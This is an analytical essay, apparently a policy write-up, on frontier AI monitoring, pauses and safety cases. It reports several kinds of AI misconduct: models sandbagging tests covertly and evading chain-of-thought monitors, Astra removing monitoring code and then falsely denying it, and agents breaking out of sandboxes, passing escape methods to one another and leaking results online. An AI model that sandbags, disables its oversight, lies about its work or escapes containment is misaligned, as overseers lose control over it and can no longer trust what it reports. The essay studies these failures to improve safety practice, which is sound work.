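The sandbagging results were worse. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to avoid detection too. A monitor built to spot sandbagging in the chain of thought flagged nearly all of the questions on which Sol sandbagged, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering test, it flagged none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

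These rates are per question or task, so the developer's position is slightly better than it sounds. A drop from 84.8% to 68.9% on 400 questions means Astra got at least about 60 wrong on purpose. If the monitor flagged a tenth of those, the developer would have six flags, and might work out what was going on by investigating each one. But a false alarm rate of 2% would produce about as many flags on the remaining questions, and on the software test there would be nothing to investigate.

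The first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice test, whatever the instructions. This part of the weakness therefore existed before Astra, but it mattered less while a specialised monitor could still read the older model's intentions.

A monitor that misses most sandbagging barely protects the developer's other tests. In the previous example, the developer needed a detection rate of at least 79% to keep a model in the lower class, and its test caught 90% of dangerous models that tried their best. If a monitor reliably exposes models that hide the ability, the detection rate stays above 79% however many of them hide it. If the monitor exposes only one in ten, the developer can rely on the test only if fewer than about 14% of dangerous models would hide the ability, compared with 12% without a monitor.

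Measurements of monitorability have a similar problem. OpenAI told Astra to be more or less monitorable in a coding test, and the model could lower its measured monitorability but not raise it. Even if a model can't raise its score, the score would be too high if the model behaved normally in the test but lowered its monitorability in use.

OpenAI tested how far the hiding goes by asking Astra to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing a coding job. It chose problems that the model needs written reasoning to solve. A monitor that saw everything always noticed the secret work. OpenAI infers that the risk may be "largely bounded" to misbehaviour that doesn't need a chain of thought.

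That boundary is moving, however. If Astra can do half an hour's mathematics without writing anything down, it may also be able to do much of its planning unmonitored, and the next model will probably be able to do more. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also reports monitoring failures when the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. Its tests measure whether the reasoning reveals the key influences on an answer, not whether a model can hide a whole task, so the results weaken OpenAI's inference without refuting it.

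A developer shouldn't automatically raise a model's class after finding that it can hide an ability on instruction, because most models that can sandbag on request may never do it otherwise. But the developer can no longer use the absence of suspicious reasoning as evidence that a low score is genuine, though high scores are unaffected. If a lower class depended on that evidence, as Astra's biology rating partly did, the developer should recalculate with a lower detection rate and raise the class if the remaining probability of sandbagging is too high.

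The developer can keep using the model for work where misbehaviour shows up in its actions, but should be much more reluctant to use it where deliberate failure looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI gives the example of a model that underperforms at AI safety research, where it would be hard to tell from actions alone whether the failure was deliberate. The same caution applies to testing other models for dangerous abilities, because a model that quietly did this badly would make the developer's evidence about its successors unreliable too.

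### When the model hides its behaviour unprompted

In its release-day statement on Astra, OpenAI wrote that its findings came "largely" from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. One test was a partial exception. OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. The monitor caught every attack when OpenAI hadn't mentioned it, and substantially fewer when OpenAI had. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack, and GPT-6 Sol showed no such change. The test is weak evidence about whether Astra would misbehave on its own, because OpenAI ordered the attack, though not the hiding.

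The cases from real work occurred in October. According to SmartMania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, a Czech account of an OpenAI report, Astra removed the monitoring from a program during a coding job for one of the company's developers. When the developer asked whether it had done so, Astra falsely denied it. Three days earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol had stopped alerts from reaching the security team after reading too much into a researcher's instruction not to send anything.

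OpenAI doesn't yet know why this happened. The models may just have been too persistent in carrying out their tasks. Astra had considered the rule protecting the monitoring and decided that its assignment gave it permission, even though another agent had told it not to switch the monitor off. A misreading could explain the removal, but it less easily explains the false answer. Models also misreport their work for more ordinary reasons, however. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models avoid monitoring on purpose.

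A developer shouldn't wait for proof of intent before it responds to a case like this. Most evidence of intent would come from the model's reasoning, which has become less reliable as evidence. It is safer to base the trigger on what the model did, either weakening its own monitoring without permission or giving a false account of having done so. Some of these cases will turn out to be innocent, and the developer can lift the restrictions when it has an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

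OpenAI gave neither October case its top priority, and the system didn't end either session automatically. This seems too lenient for the false answer, even if that answer did no damage. A developer that can't get a true answer to a direct question about monitoring has lost one of its easiest checks. OpenAI has since set an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It is also working on a system that will stop any category of work that lacks a safety justification.

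If the developer confirms that a model hides its behaviour unprompted, it should assume the highest plausible class for the model in every area where the lower class depended on the model's cooperation. It should disregard clean results from tests the model could have recognised or influenced until someone reproduces them without relying on the model's cooperation. The developer should also stop using the model for any work it can't check independently, and look for the same behaviour in models it trained in the same way. It may also have a legal duty to report the deception.

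When a model is harder to monitor, OpenAI is less likely to confirm a case of unprompted hiding, even if the model is doing it. A year without a confirmed case would have been decent evidence that the behaviour was absent in a model whose reasoning was easy to read, but it would be weaker evidence for Astra. OpenAI would have to look harder to be equally confident.

### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

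In August, OpenAI had said its approach relied on monitoring, alignment and security, each reinforcing the others. When monitoring got weaker, OpenAI relied more on alignment. For a large release, it considers the model's own alignment the main way to prevent harm and writes that "there is no substitute for this". Monitoring lets the company see what its models do and adds a layer of protection.

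Astra's alignment results were much better than Sol's. When a warning blocked the way to finishing a task, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work without extra instructions about asking for approval, Sol caused some harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as the model works, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. It can't pause some API requests because it can't link them into one conversation. OpenAI accepts that the monitor may miss things or step in too late to prevent harm.

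How much harm gets past a monitor depends on how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor misses it, so a large enough improvement in behaviour can make up for worse monitoring. How confidently OpenAI can say this happened with Astra depends on how well it can measure the improvement.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, who said he was "deeply worried" and that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the time of the release that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Outside the company, *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's openness but argues that it played down how much monitorability it had lost.

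Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* reports that OpenAI later dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, who have since called for chain-of-thought monitoring to be preserved. OpenAI said they had broken company policy by sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

### Whether the alignment results can carry the weight

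One objection to the release is that its justification is circular. OpenAI cites good alignment results to justify a release with weaker monitoring, but some of those results depend on the monitoring.

The clearest case is the replay of past coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought is less informative than Sol's. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and raised no false alarms. Sol would then have misbehaved about 81 times, and the monitor would have missed 8 of them. The estimate for Astra depends on how far the detection rate fell.

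| Detection rate for Astra | Flags | Actual cases | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34 | 38 | 4 |
| 80% | 34 | 43 | 9 |
| 42% | 34 | 81 | 47 |

If the rate fell only to 80%, Astra would still have misbehaved about half as often as Sol, but slightly more cases would have gone unnoticed. If it fell to 42%, Astra would have behaved no better than Sol. A drop that large seems unlikely, since many of the flagged cases involved visible actions such as using a credential without permission. A drop to 80% is more plausible, and it would be enough to cancel the benefit that matters most for the release, which is fewer unnoticed cases.

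Several other tests avoid this problem because OpenAI could score them by what Astra did, such as whether it attacked a planted target or made an unauthorised payment. But these are mostly artificial scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests. The tests that depend least on reading the model's reasoning are also the easiest to recognise. The replays are OpenAI's most realistic evidence, but they depend heavily on reading that reasoning. Apollo Research, which often saw Astra mention being evaluated, declined to conclude much from its low rates of misbehaviour.

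OpenAI has responded to the worry that Astra may recognize when it is being tested. It built several of the tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have learned to pass those tests. It also didn't train Astra on planted targets like the ones in its test. In the replays, Astra still did better than Sol after OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned being tested. The models also reasoned about grading and oversight at almost the same rate in the replays as in real use. OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons openly about its grading deserve the same caution as tests the model saw in training, and it considers the results together with the remaining failures.

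This is a fair reply to the charge that Astra had merely memorised good behaviour. It is less convincing for a model that recognises tests without writing that down, because most of OpenAI's checks for recognition read the chain of thought. Those checks can find less as a model gains control over its reasoning. OpenAI considers another check more informative, in which a judge model struggled to tell the replays from real work. This check doesn't need Astra to mention being tested, but the judge was Sol, and Astra may notice differences that Sol misses.

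Results from outside OpenAI are mixed. AISI found no unprompted sabotage when Astra helped with simulated AI safety research. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity simulations, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%. Part of this difference may reflect skill, since a weaker model could attempt the attack and fail. The behaviour also became much rarer when AISI stated explicitly what was off limits. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra is better behaved in all settings.

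Astra is probably better behaved than Sol in ordinary work, where several kinds of evidence agree. The evidence is much weaker for rare and deliberate misbehaviour, the kind a developer most needs monitoring to catch.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Astra's design gave critics another reason to worry. An ordinary language model passes text once through a stack of layers to produce the next token, and a reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, which it feeds back in as input. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the model passes its internal results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that this method can match an ordinary design's performance with 50 to 90% less computing power. But monitors can't read the reasoning the model does in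 the extra passes.

The Information, a technology publication, reported in early September that OpenAI had used the method in Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that if this was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Marcus (2026) argued in *Red Alert* that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that the method could make such monitoring difficult or impossible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had reconstructed that break-in largely by reading the agents' chains of thought.

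Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

That denial covers only control over written reasoning, whereas the obvious worry about recurrent depth is that the model can do more without writing. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that better pre-training and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become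 harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Pachocki was probably right that the trend would continue without recurrent depth, though architecture can probably add to it, as the critics argued. OpenAI hasn't shown how much of Astra's improvement at unwritten reasoning came from its design.

Several critics worried less about Astra than about what would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, had already recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper and that it also recommended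 that developers report such effects.

Why a model's reasoning became hard to read makes little difference to its risk class or day-to-day restrictions, because a missed case is equally harmful whatever the cause. The cause does affect what the developer does next. The developer can reverse an architectural choice in its next model, but if ordinary training is responsible, the developer needs other ways of monitoring and should expect its competitors to have the same problem.

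### A limit without a number

OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It didn't say what the limit was. It planned to share more about its approach in the following months.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became an early test of the promise. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and released the model. thezvi, who wrote the paper, sees no plan to fix the problem, but he acknowledges that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts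 at sabotage or escape.

By OpenAI's own account, this was further degradation, at least in some tests. It may have stayed within the limit, or OpenAI may have thought it had found the new evidence of alignment that its promise allows for. Nobody outside the company can tell, and the limit can't reassure outsiders because they don't know what it is.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that would start with whether developers can reliably monitor a model, but it has not published a figure. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI self-improvement, had called in September for companies to agree on shared bounds. Shared bounds would help because a company that sets a strict limit alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

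A limit based on g-mean² would be a poor choice because fewer false alarms can offset a lower detection rate in the score. A minimum detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate would be better, measured on planted cases with the monitor that the company uses. The company should apply this minimum to each kind of misbehaviour separately. Astra's monitors do very well against blatant attacks and very badly against sandbagging, so their average performance might look tolerable.

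The company would also have to make sure that a model didn't meet the limit just by appearing monitorable. If it rewarded a model for reasoning that looked monitorable, the model might learn to write reassuring text that had little to do with what it was doing. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without this effect. Until it has one, it should keep the tests used to check the limit out of training, and set the limit high enough that the monitors can still detect when a model falls below it.

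## Pausing, restricting and resuming work while measurement is missing

Staff who receive an alarm about a running model have minutes to decide whether to stop it, usually before they know what happened. Over the next days and weeks, the developer has to decide what else to stop and what evidence would justify starting again. OpenAI faced these decisions several times in 2026, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the company itself.

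### The first hour

Under rules it announced in August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the activity.

Under this rule, the job stops if staff are still unsure when the time runs out. If they had to prove a breach before stopping it, the job could keep running for as long as they were unsure. The rule makes sense when a pause costs much less than a breach. Suppose pausing a job wastes $50,000 and prevents $10 million of damage if the breach is real. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of a real breach is above 0.5%, so staff would need to be at least 99.5% sure that the alarm was false before letting the job continue.

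However, the model can keep working while staff investigate, so up to an hour may pass between detection and the pause. For the most serious alarms, it would be safer to stop the job immediately and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to restart it. OpenAI can now do this. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can stop a job through Control Room. Output then ends within 35 seconds.

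The 30-minute rules also depend on an alarm, so nobody gets paged if a monitor misses an action or isn't running. Control Room blocks all requests if it goes down. In November, that rule already covered research on frontier models and was about to cover OpenAI's other research. Likewise, a job whose monitor has stopped reporting should lose its permission to run, even if nothing suspicious has happened.

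Customers get a more lenient rule. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. The user then makes the decision, but they want the task finished and may not understand why the monitor paused it. That's tolerable if the model would only change the user's own files, but much less so if it might harm somebody else.

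OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing that work uses. If it used half, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Unlike the burden of a pause, this extra computing continues for as long as the models run.

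### How testing resumed too early in July

The Hugging Face incident began with a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents found ways to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to isolate them, and shared the methods on an improvised message board. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage on an internal software server. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, blocked a known route to higher privileges and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the server, which also happened to clear the message board. After these repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

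OpenAI had fixed the faults it could see but had not worked out the implications of its agents teaching each other to get past its controls. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

This was a security failure, and missing measurement made it worse. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. According to The Next Web, Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect used its estimate of the model's ability to decide whether to monitor it, so underestimating the model also removed one of the best ways to correct the estimate.

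The August rules only partly fix this. They apply only to models at least as capable as Sol, so somebody still has to judge a model's capability before deciding whether to monitor it. It would be safer to monitor every new model that has tools until tests show it to be weak.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incident. This gives customers some reassurance, but OpenAI had deliberately run the original test without the usual safeguards.

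### What OpenAI stopped, and why

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Dates in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Disclosed in July, after OpenAI had restored access | Bad result: the model took unauthorised actions in real use |
| Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, lifted case by case | Security failure and missing monitoring |
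| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Security failure and missing monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Missing evidence that the model would behave well and that safeguards would hold |
| Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | From 7 August, lifted case by case | Bad result: tests could not rule out Critical |
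| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Security failure, which the monitor caught |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September, never lifted | Bad result: the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation |

None of these pauses began because a capability test had stopped producing usable results. The hold on the largest training run comes closest. OpenAI cited no bad result from that run, but held it back while assessing models' behaviour in smaller runs, checking its safeguards and gathering more evidence of alignment. This is roughly precautionary classification applied to training.

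After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed workloads one by one. This order seems right. A broad stop is quick because nobody has to work out which jobs are dangerous, and individual review requires each team to show that its work is safe. But the process was slow. On 18 August many of the Astra workloads were still waiting, and Mia Glaese, OpenAI's safety lead, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

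OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. This order matters because a developer that also stops safety tests during a pause can't collect the evidence it needs to end the pause.

The September pause had a clearer trigger. OpenAI had replaced live internet access during training with an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web. On 20 September a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached an outside chatbot. The Insider reports that, by OpenAI's account, the monitor caught this, so measurement was still working when containment failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause in its headline to a different set of incidents, but OpenAI's own statement links it to the escape.

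GPT-6.1 Astra is the simplest case, because OpenAI's tests produced a usable result and the company acted on it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work.

Cancelling a release keeps a model from outside customers, but the model can still cause trouble outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how the unreleased model that OpenAI had earlier withdrawn from internal use ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A developer that holds back a release because a model exceeds its authorisation should therefore restrict internal use too.

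### When testing becomes the hazard

On 23 July Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its models. The Next Web reports that misconfigured evaluations had let three Claude models gain unauthorised access to real organisations. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic described stricter evaluation rules, including a temporary suspension of some tests that gave models internet access.

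OpenAI had the same problem with outside testers. On 29 July Irregular notified the company that a hacking exercise had been connected to the public internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no access. OpenAI reports that in one test the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain.

In these tests a model tries to attack something, so a mistake in the set-up does more damage when the model is stronger, and the stronger models are the ones whose class matters most. Stopping the tests is clearly right if the environment leaks, but the developer then loses measurement by its own decision, while it still has a commercial reason to keep releasing models. An Anthropic model finished during the halt would have lacked external cybersecurity results that earlier models had.

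A developer can limit the loss by stopping only the tests that need an internet connection. For example, a model can look for flaws in source code on an isolated machine. OpenAI now believes that most evaluations don't need the live internet, so the developer should need to halt all testing only until it has checked which environments are isolated.

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had already halted some evaluations by then, a much narrower step than pausing training.

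Anthropic took a larger step in November, when it postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety than it had at the time. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and continued smaller-scale research. The delay disrupted Anthropic's work less than a full stop would have, and it came before anything had gone wrong with the new model.

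### What supported the class of models already in use

Customers kept using existing models while developers paused tests. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 17 days before it stopped evaluating its most capable models in September. During the pause, Astra's risk classes depended mainly on tests run before its release.

Astra had already built working attacks on hardened systems, which was enough to support the Critical rating in cybersecurity even after testing paused. The decision not to rate it Critical in biology was less secure, because it relied on low scores that Astra might have produced by sandbagging. The pause didn't make those scores less reliable, but it prevented evaluators from checking whether Astra had sandbagged.

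Monitoring customers' use can't replace the missing capability measurements. It can show that a model keeps ignoring restrictions or that people are trying to misuse it, but customers rarely push a model to the limit of a dangerous ability, and the safeguards are meant to stop those who try. A month in which monitoring finds no problems is therefore some evidence that the safeguards work, but very little evidence that the model is below a capability threshold.

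A developer can reasonably keep a deployed model in its class while testing is halted if the earlier tests were sound and the model hasn't changed. But it should freeze the model's configuration until testing resumes. It should also avoid widening access, because more users are more likely to find an ability the tests missed. If somebody discovers a new way round the safeguards, the developer should tighten access straight away, since it can't test how much the discovery matters.

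A new model has no earlier results of its own, so if the developer can't run the tests required for a lower class, it should put the model in the higher class or wait until it can run them.

### The evidence for starting again

OpenAI gave different evidence each time it resumed work, and some of it was much better than the rest.

An unreleased OpenAI model had worked persistently enough to help disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. IT Brief UK reports that the same persistence gave it more opportunities to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI halted access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training on this weakness produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews a whole task instead of one action at a time, then restored access with restrictions.

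OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is useful evidence because a model can learn to pass a test without improving elsewhere. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside OpenAI had counted the remaining incidents. Outsiders could not question the decision at the time because OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer.

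The evidence for restarting the largest training run on 28 August was thinner. OpenAI said it had put new safety and security requirements in place, and it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It also published Astra's good results on tests of whether a model respects restrictions. But the run was for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently. The evidence from OpenAI's smaller runs has the same limitation. OpenAI itself cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason rigorous safety arguments for AI are hard to make.

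OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It didn't announce this until 23 October, but it gave more detail than before. Teams of agents, powered by its strongest cybersecurity models, had tried to break out of the research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that the agents got limited internet access through "almost every one" of the services it had left connected for purposes such as logging and authentication. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate them from the underlying computer, and found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

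OpenAI repaired weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its report that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This evidence fits the cause of the pause, because containment had failed and OpenAI tested containment by attacking it. The number of holes the agents found also makes the result more credible, because it shows they were good at finding them.

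Still, "trivially" doesn't rule out routes that take some effort, and the claim depends on how well the monitors work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI's assurance also doesn't clearly cover the research environments, where training takes place.

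A model in training may also become better at escaping than the agents that tested its containment. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous attacks on containment, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's promise to include them in the safety cases used to decide whether training proceeds.

OpenAI still trains frontier models without live internet access. It plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it hasn't described those safeguards. The restriction is sensible, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI has lifted it too early.

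OpenAI never lifted the restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Replacing a model is a legitimate way to end a restriction, as long as the replacement passes the tests the old model failed. The developer should publish both models' results side by side so that readers can see whether the problem has gone.

### Who approves a restart

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. But *Path to Astra* doesn't name anyone who approved the restart on 28 August, and The Straits Times doesn't name an approver for the one on 1 October.

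The leadership probably made both decisions. If so, the people under the most pressure to end the pauses also judged the evidence for ending them. It would help if OpenAI named the approver and published the advisory group's recommendation, particularly when the leadership rejected it. An outside body could also have the power to delay a restart for a few days to examine the evidence.

### What a sound rule would require

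The evidence for lifting a restriction should show that the problem that caused it has been fixed. For example, better containment doesn't fix a faulty capability test, and a good alignment score doesn't fix a network security flaw.

After a loss of measurement, the developer should repair or replace the test and show that it catches planted cases. The new test may need to be better than the old one, because the failure can be evidence that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the test's failure raised the probability of danger from 20% to 43%. With a 5% break-even, a replacement test would then need a detection rate of at least 93%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to catch 42 out of 42 planted cases, compared with 13 out of 13 for the lower rate that was enough before.

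After a bad result, the model should pass both the test it failed and a new one that the developer didn't use in training. After a security failure, the developer should explain the cause and have a team that didn't make the repairs try to break them. OpenAI's early repairs in July wouldn't have met this requirement, because the company didn't yet understand what the agents were doing.

The developer should run the tests on the current model. A model changes continually during training, so a developer restarting a long run should repeat the tests at fixed points and stop if any test fails. Good results from a smaller run can justify starting the long run, but not finishing it without further checks.

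An outside reviewer should verify the most important repairs. METR and Redwood, for example, could do some of this quickly by retrying their own exploits. Waiting for a full outside review might extend a pause from days to months, so a developer could reasonably restart on a small scale first, with a fixed date for the outside check and an automatic stop if it doesn't happen by then.

The developer should usually lower the model's class last, after lifting restrictions, because it can widen access in steps and reverse a step that goes badly, while a lower class may remove several safeguards at once. If it raised the class only because a test was missing, a low enough score on a validated test is enough to lower it again. If the model has demonstrated the dangerous ability, a later low score isn't enough. The developer would have to change the model and then show that skilled testers can't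 bring the ability back, even by retraining the model.

Permission to resume should expire. Amodei's plan is similar in that Anthropic will extend its delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. OpenAI could make expiry automatic. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. If each approval had an end date, Control Room could refuse further requests after that date until somebody reviewed new evidence and renewed the approval.

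## Repairing a safety case when its evidence fails

A developer that needs an approved safety case to run a model also needs to know what happens to the case when some of its evidence turns out to be worthless. It can work this out only if it has written down which conclusions depend on which evidence.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for hacking. It builds the case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Evidence, such as a test result or expert review, directly supports a narrow claim. An argument explains why several narrow claims, if true, establish a broad one. The developer also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false despite its evidence.

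Most of the arguments either split a claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack the model might assist, or replace something the developer can't test with something it can, such as practice targets in place of a real power station. Either step needs a further claim that the parts cover everything that matters or that the practice targets resemble the real ones.

### A short inability argument

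In the template's worked example, a technical non-expert uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. The developer wants to show that the model can't make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of characters in a target system. In simplified form, the argument needs four claims:

1. A model that could give this much help would reach a set pass mark, provided it tried and the testers used it well.
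2. This model scored below the pass mark.
3. The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as the attacker could.
4. The model did not hold back.

If all four are true, the model can't give this much help. Claim 2 is the test result, and the other three concern whether that result means what it seems to. To support claim 1, the developer can have people of known skill attempt the challenges, although volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. For claim 3, it can document its prompts and tools and have outsiders review the transcripts. For claim 4, it can retrain the model on correct solutions, which makes an ability harder to hide.

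*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case with the same structure, with a "red line" for each of several dangerous abilities. It warns that such a case might not be sound or sufficient even for near-term systems.

### Taking the evidence away

| Claim | Test at its ceiling | Doubts about elicitation | Possible sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A capable model would pass | Stands | Stands | Stands |
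| 2. This model scored below the pass mark | Falls | Stands | Stands |
| 3. The testers drew out the ability | Stands, but no longer helps | Falls | Stands |
| 4. The model did not hold back | Stands, but no longer helps | Stands | Falls |
| The model can't give this much help | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

In all three columns, the conclusion loses its support, but the developer doesn't learn that it is false. Claim 1 is only that any model able to help with a real attack would pass the challenges, so a model that solves nearly all of them may still be unable to help with one. The developer can restore the argument with harder challenges if the model fails them.

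Doubts about elicitation do more damage to a safety case when the attacker is sophisticated. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation effort for unskilled attackers but want the best available methods for sophisticated ones. A state, for example, might retrain the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen. That possibility would defeat an argument about state hackers but not one about non-experts.

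Possible sandbagging damages a safety case the most, because a model that hides an ability in one test could do the same in every test it recognises. The developer therefore has to strike out claim 4 wherever it appears, including in the safety case for biology. Better prompts won't help if the model is failing deliberately. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but by 2026 Astra could sandbag when instructed to.

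Their main remedy is to retrain the model on worked solutions. The retraining also supports claim 3, so both claims lose support if it doesn't work. It could fail because the solutions are poor or because the model doesn't learn to apply them to new problems. Barnett and Thiergart add that retraining can't reveal an ability for which humans have no examples, such as finding a type of flaw that nobody has discovered.

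Failed evidence can also undermine conclusions about scenarios that nobody tested. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything worse. This saves a lot of work. But if the argument about the easiest scenarios fails, the developer no longer has a reason to dismiss the harder ones.

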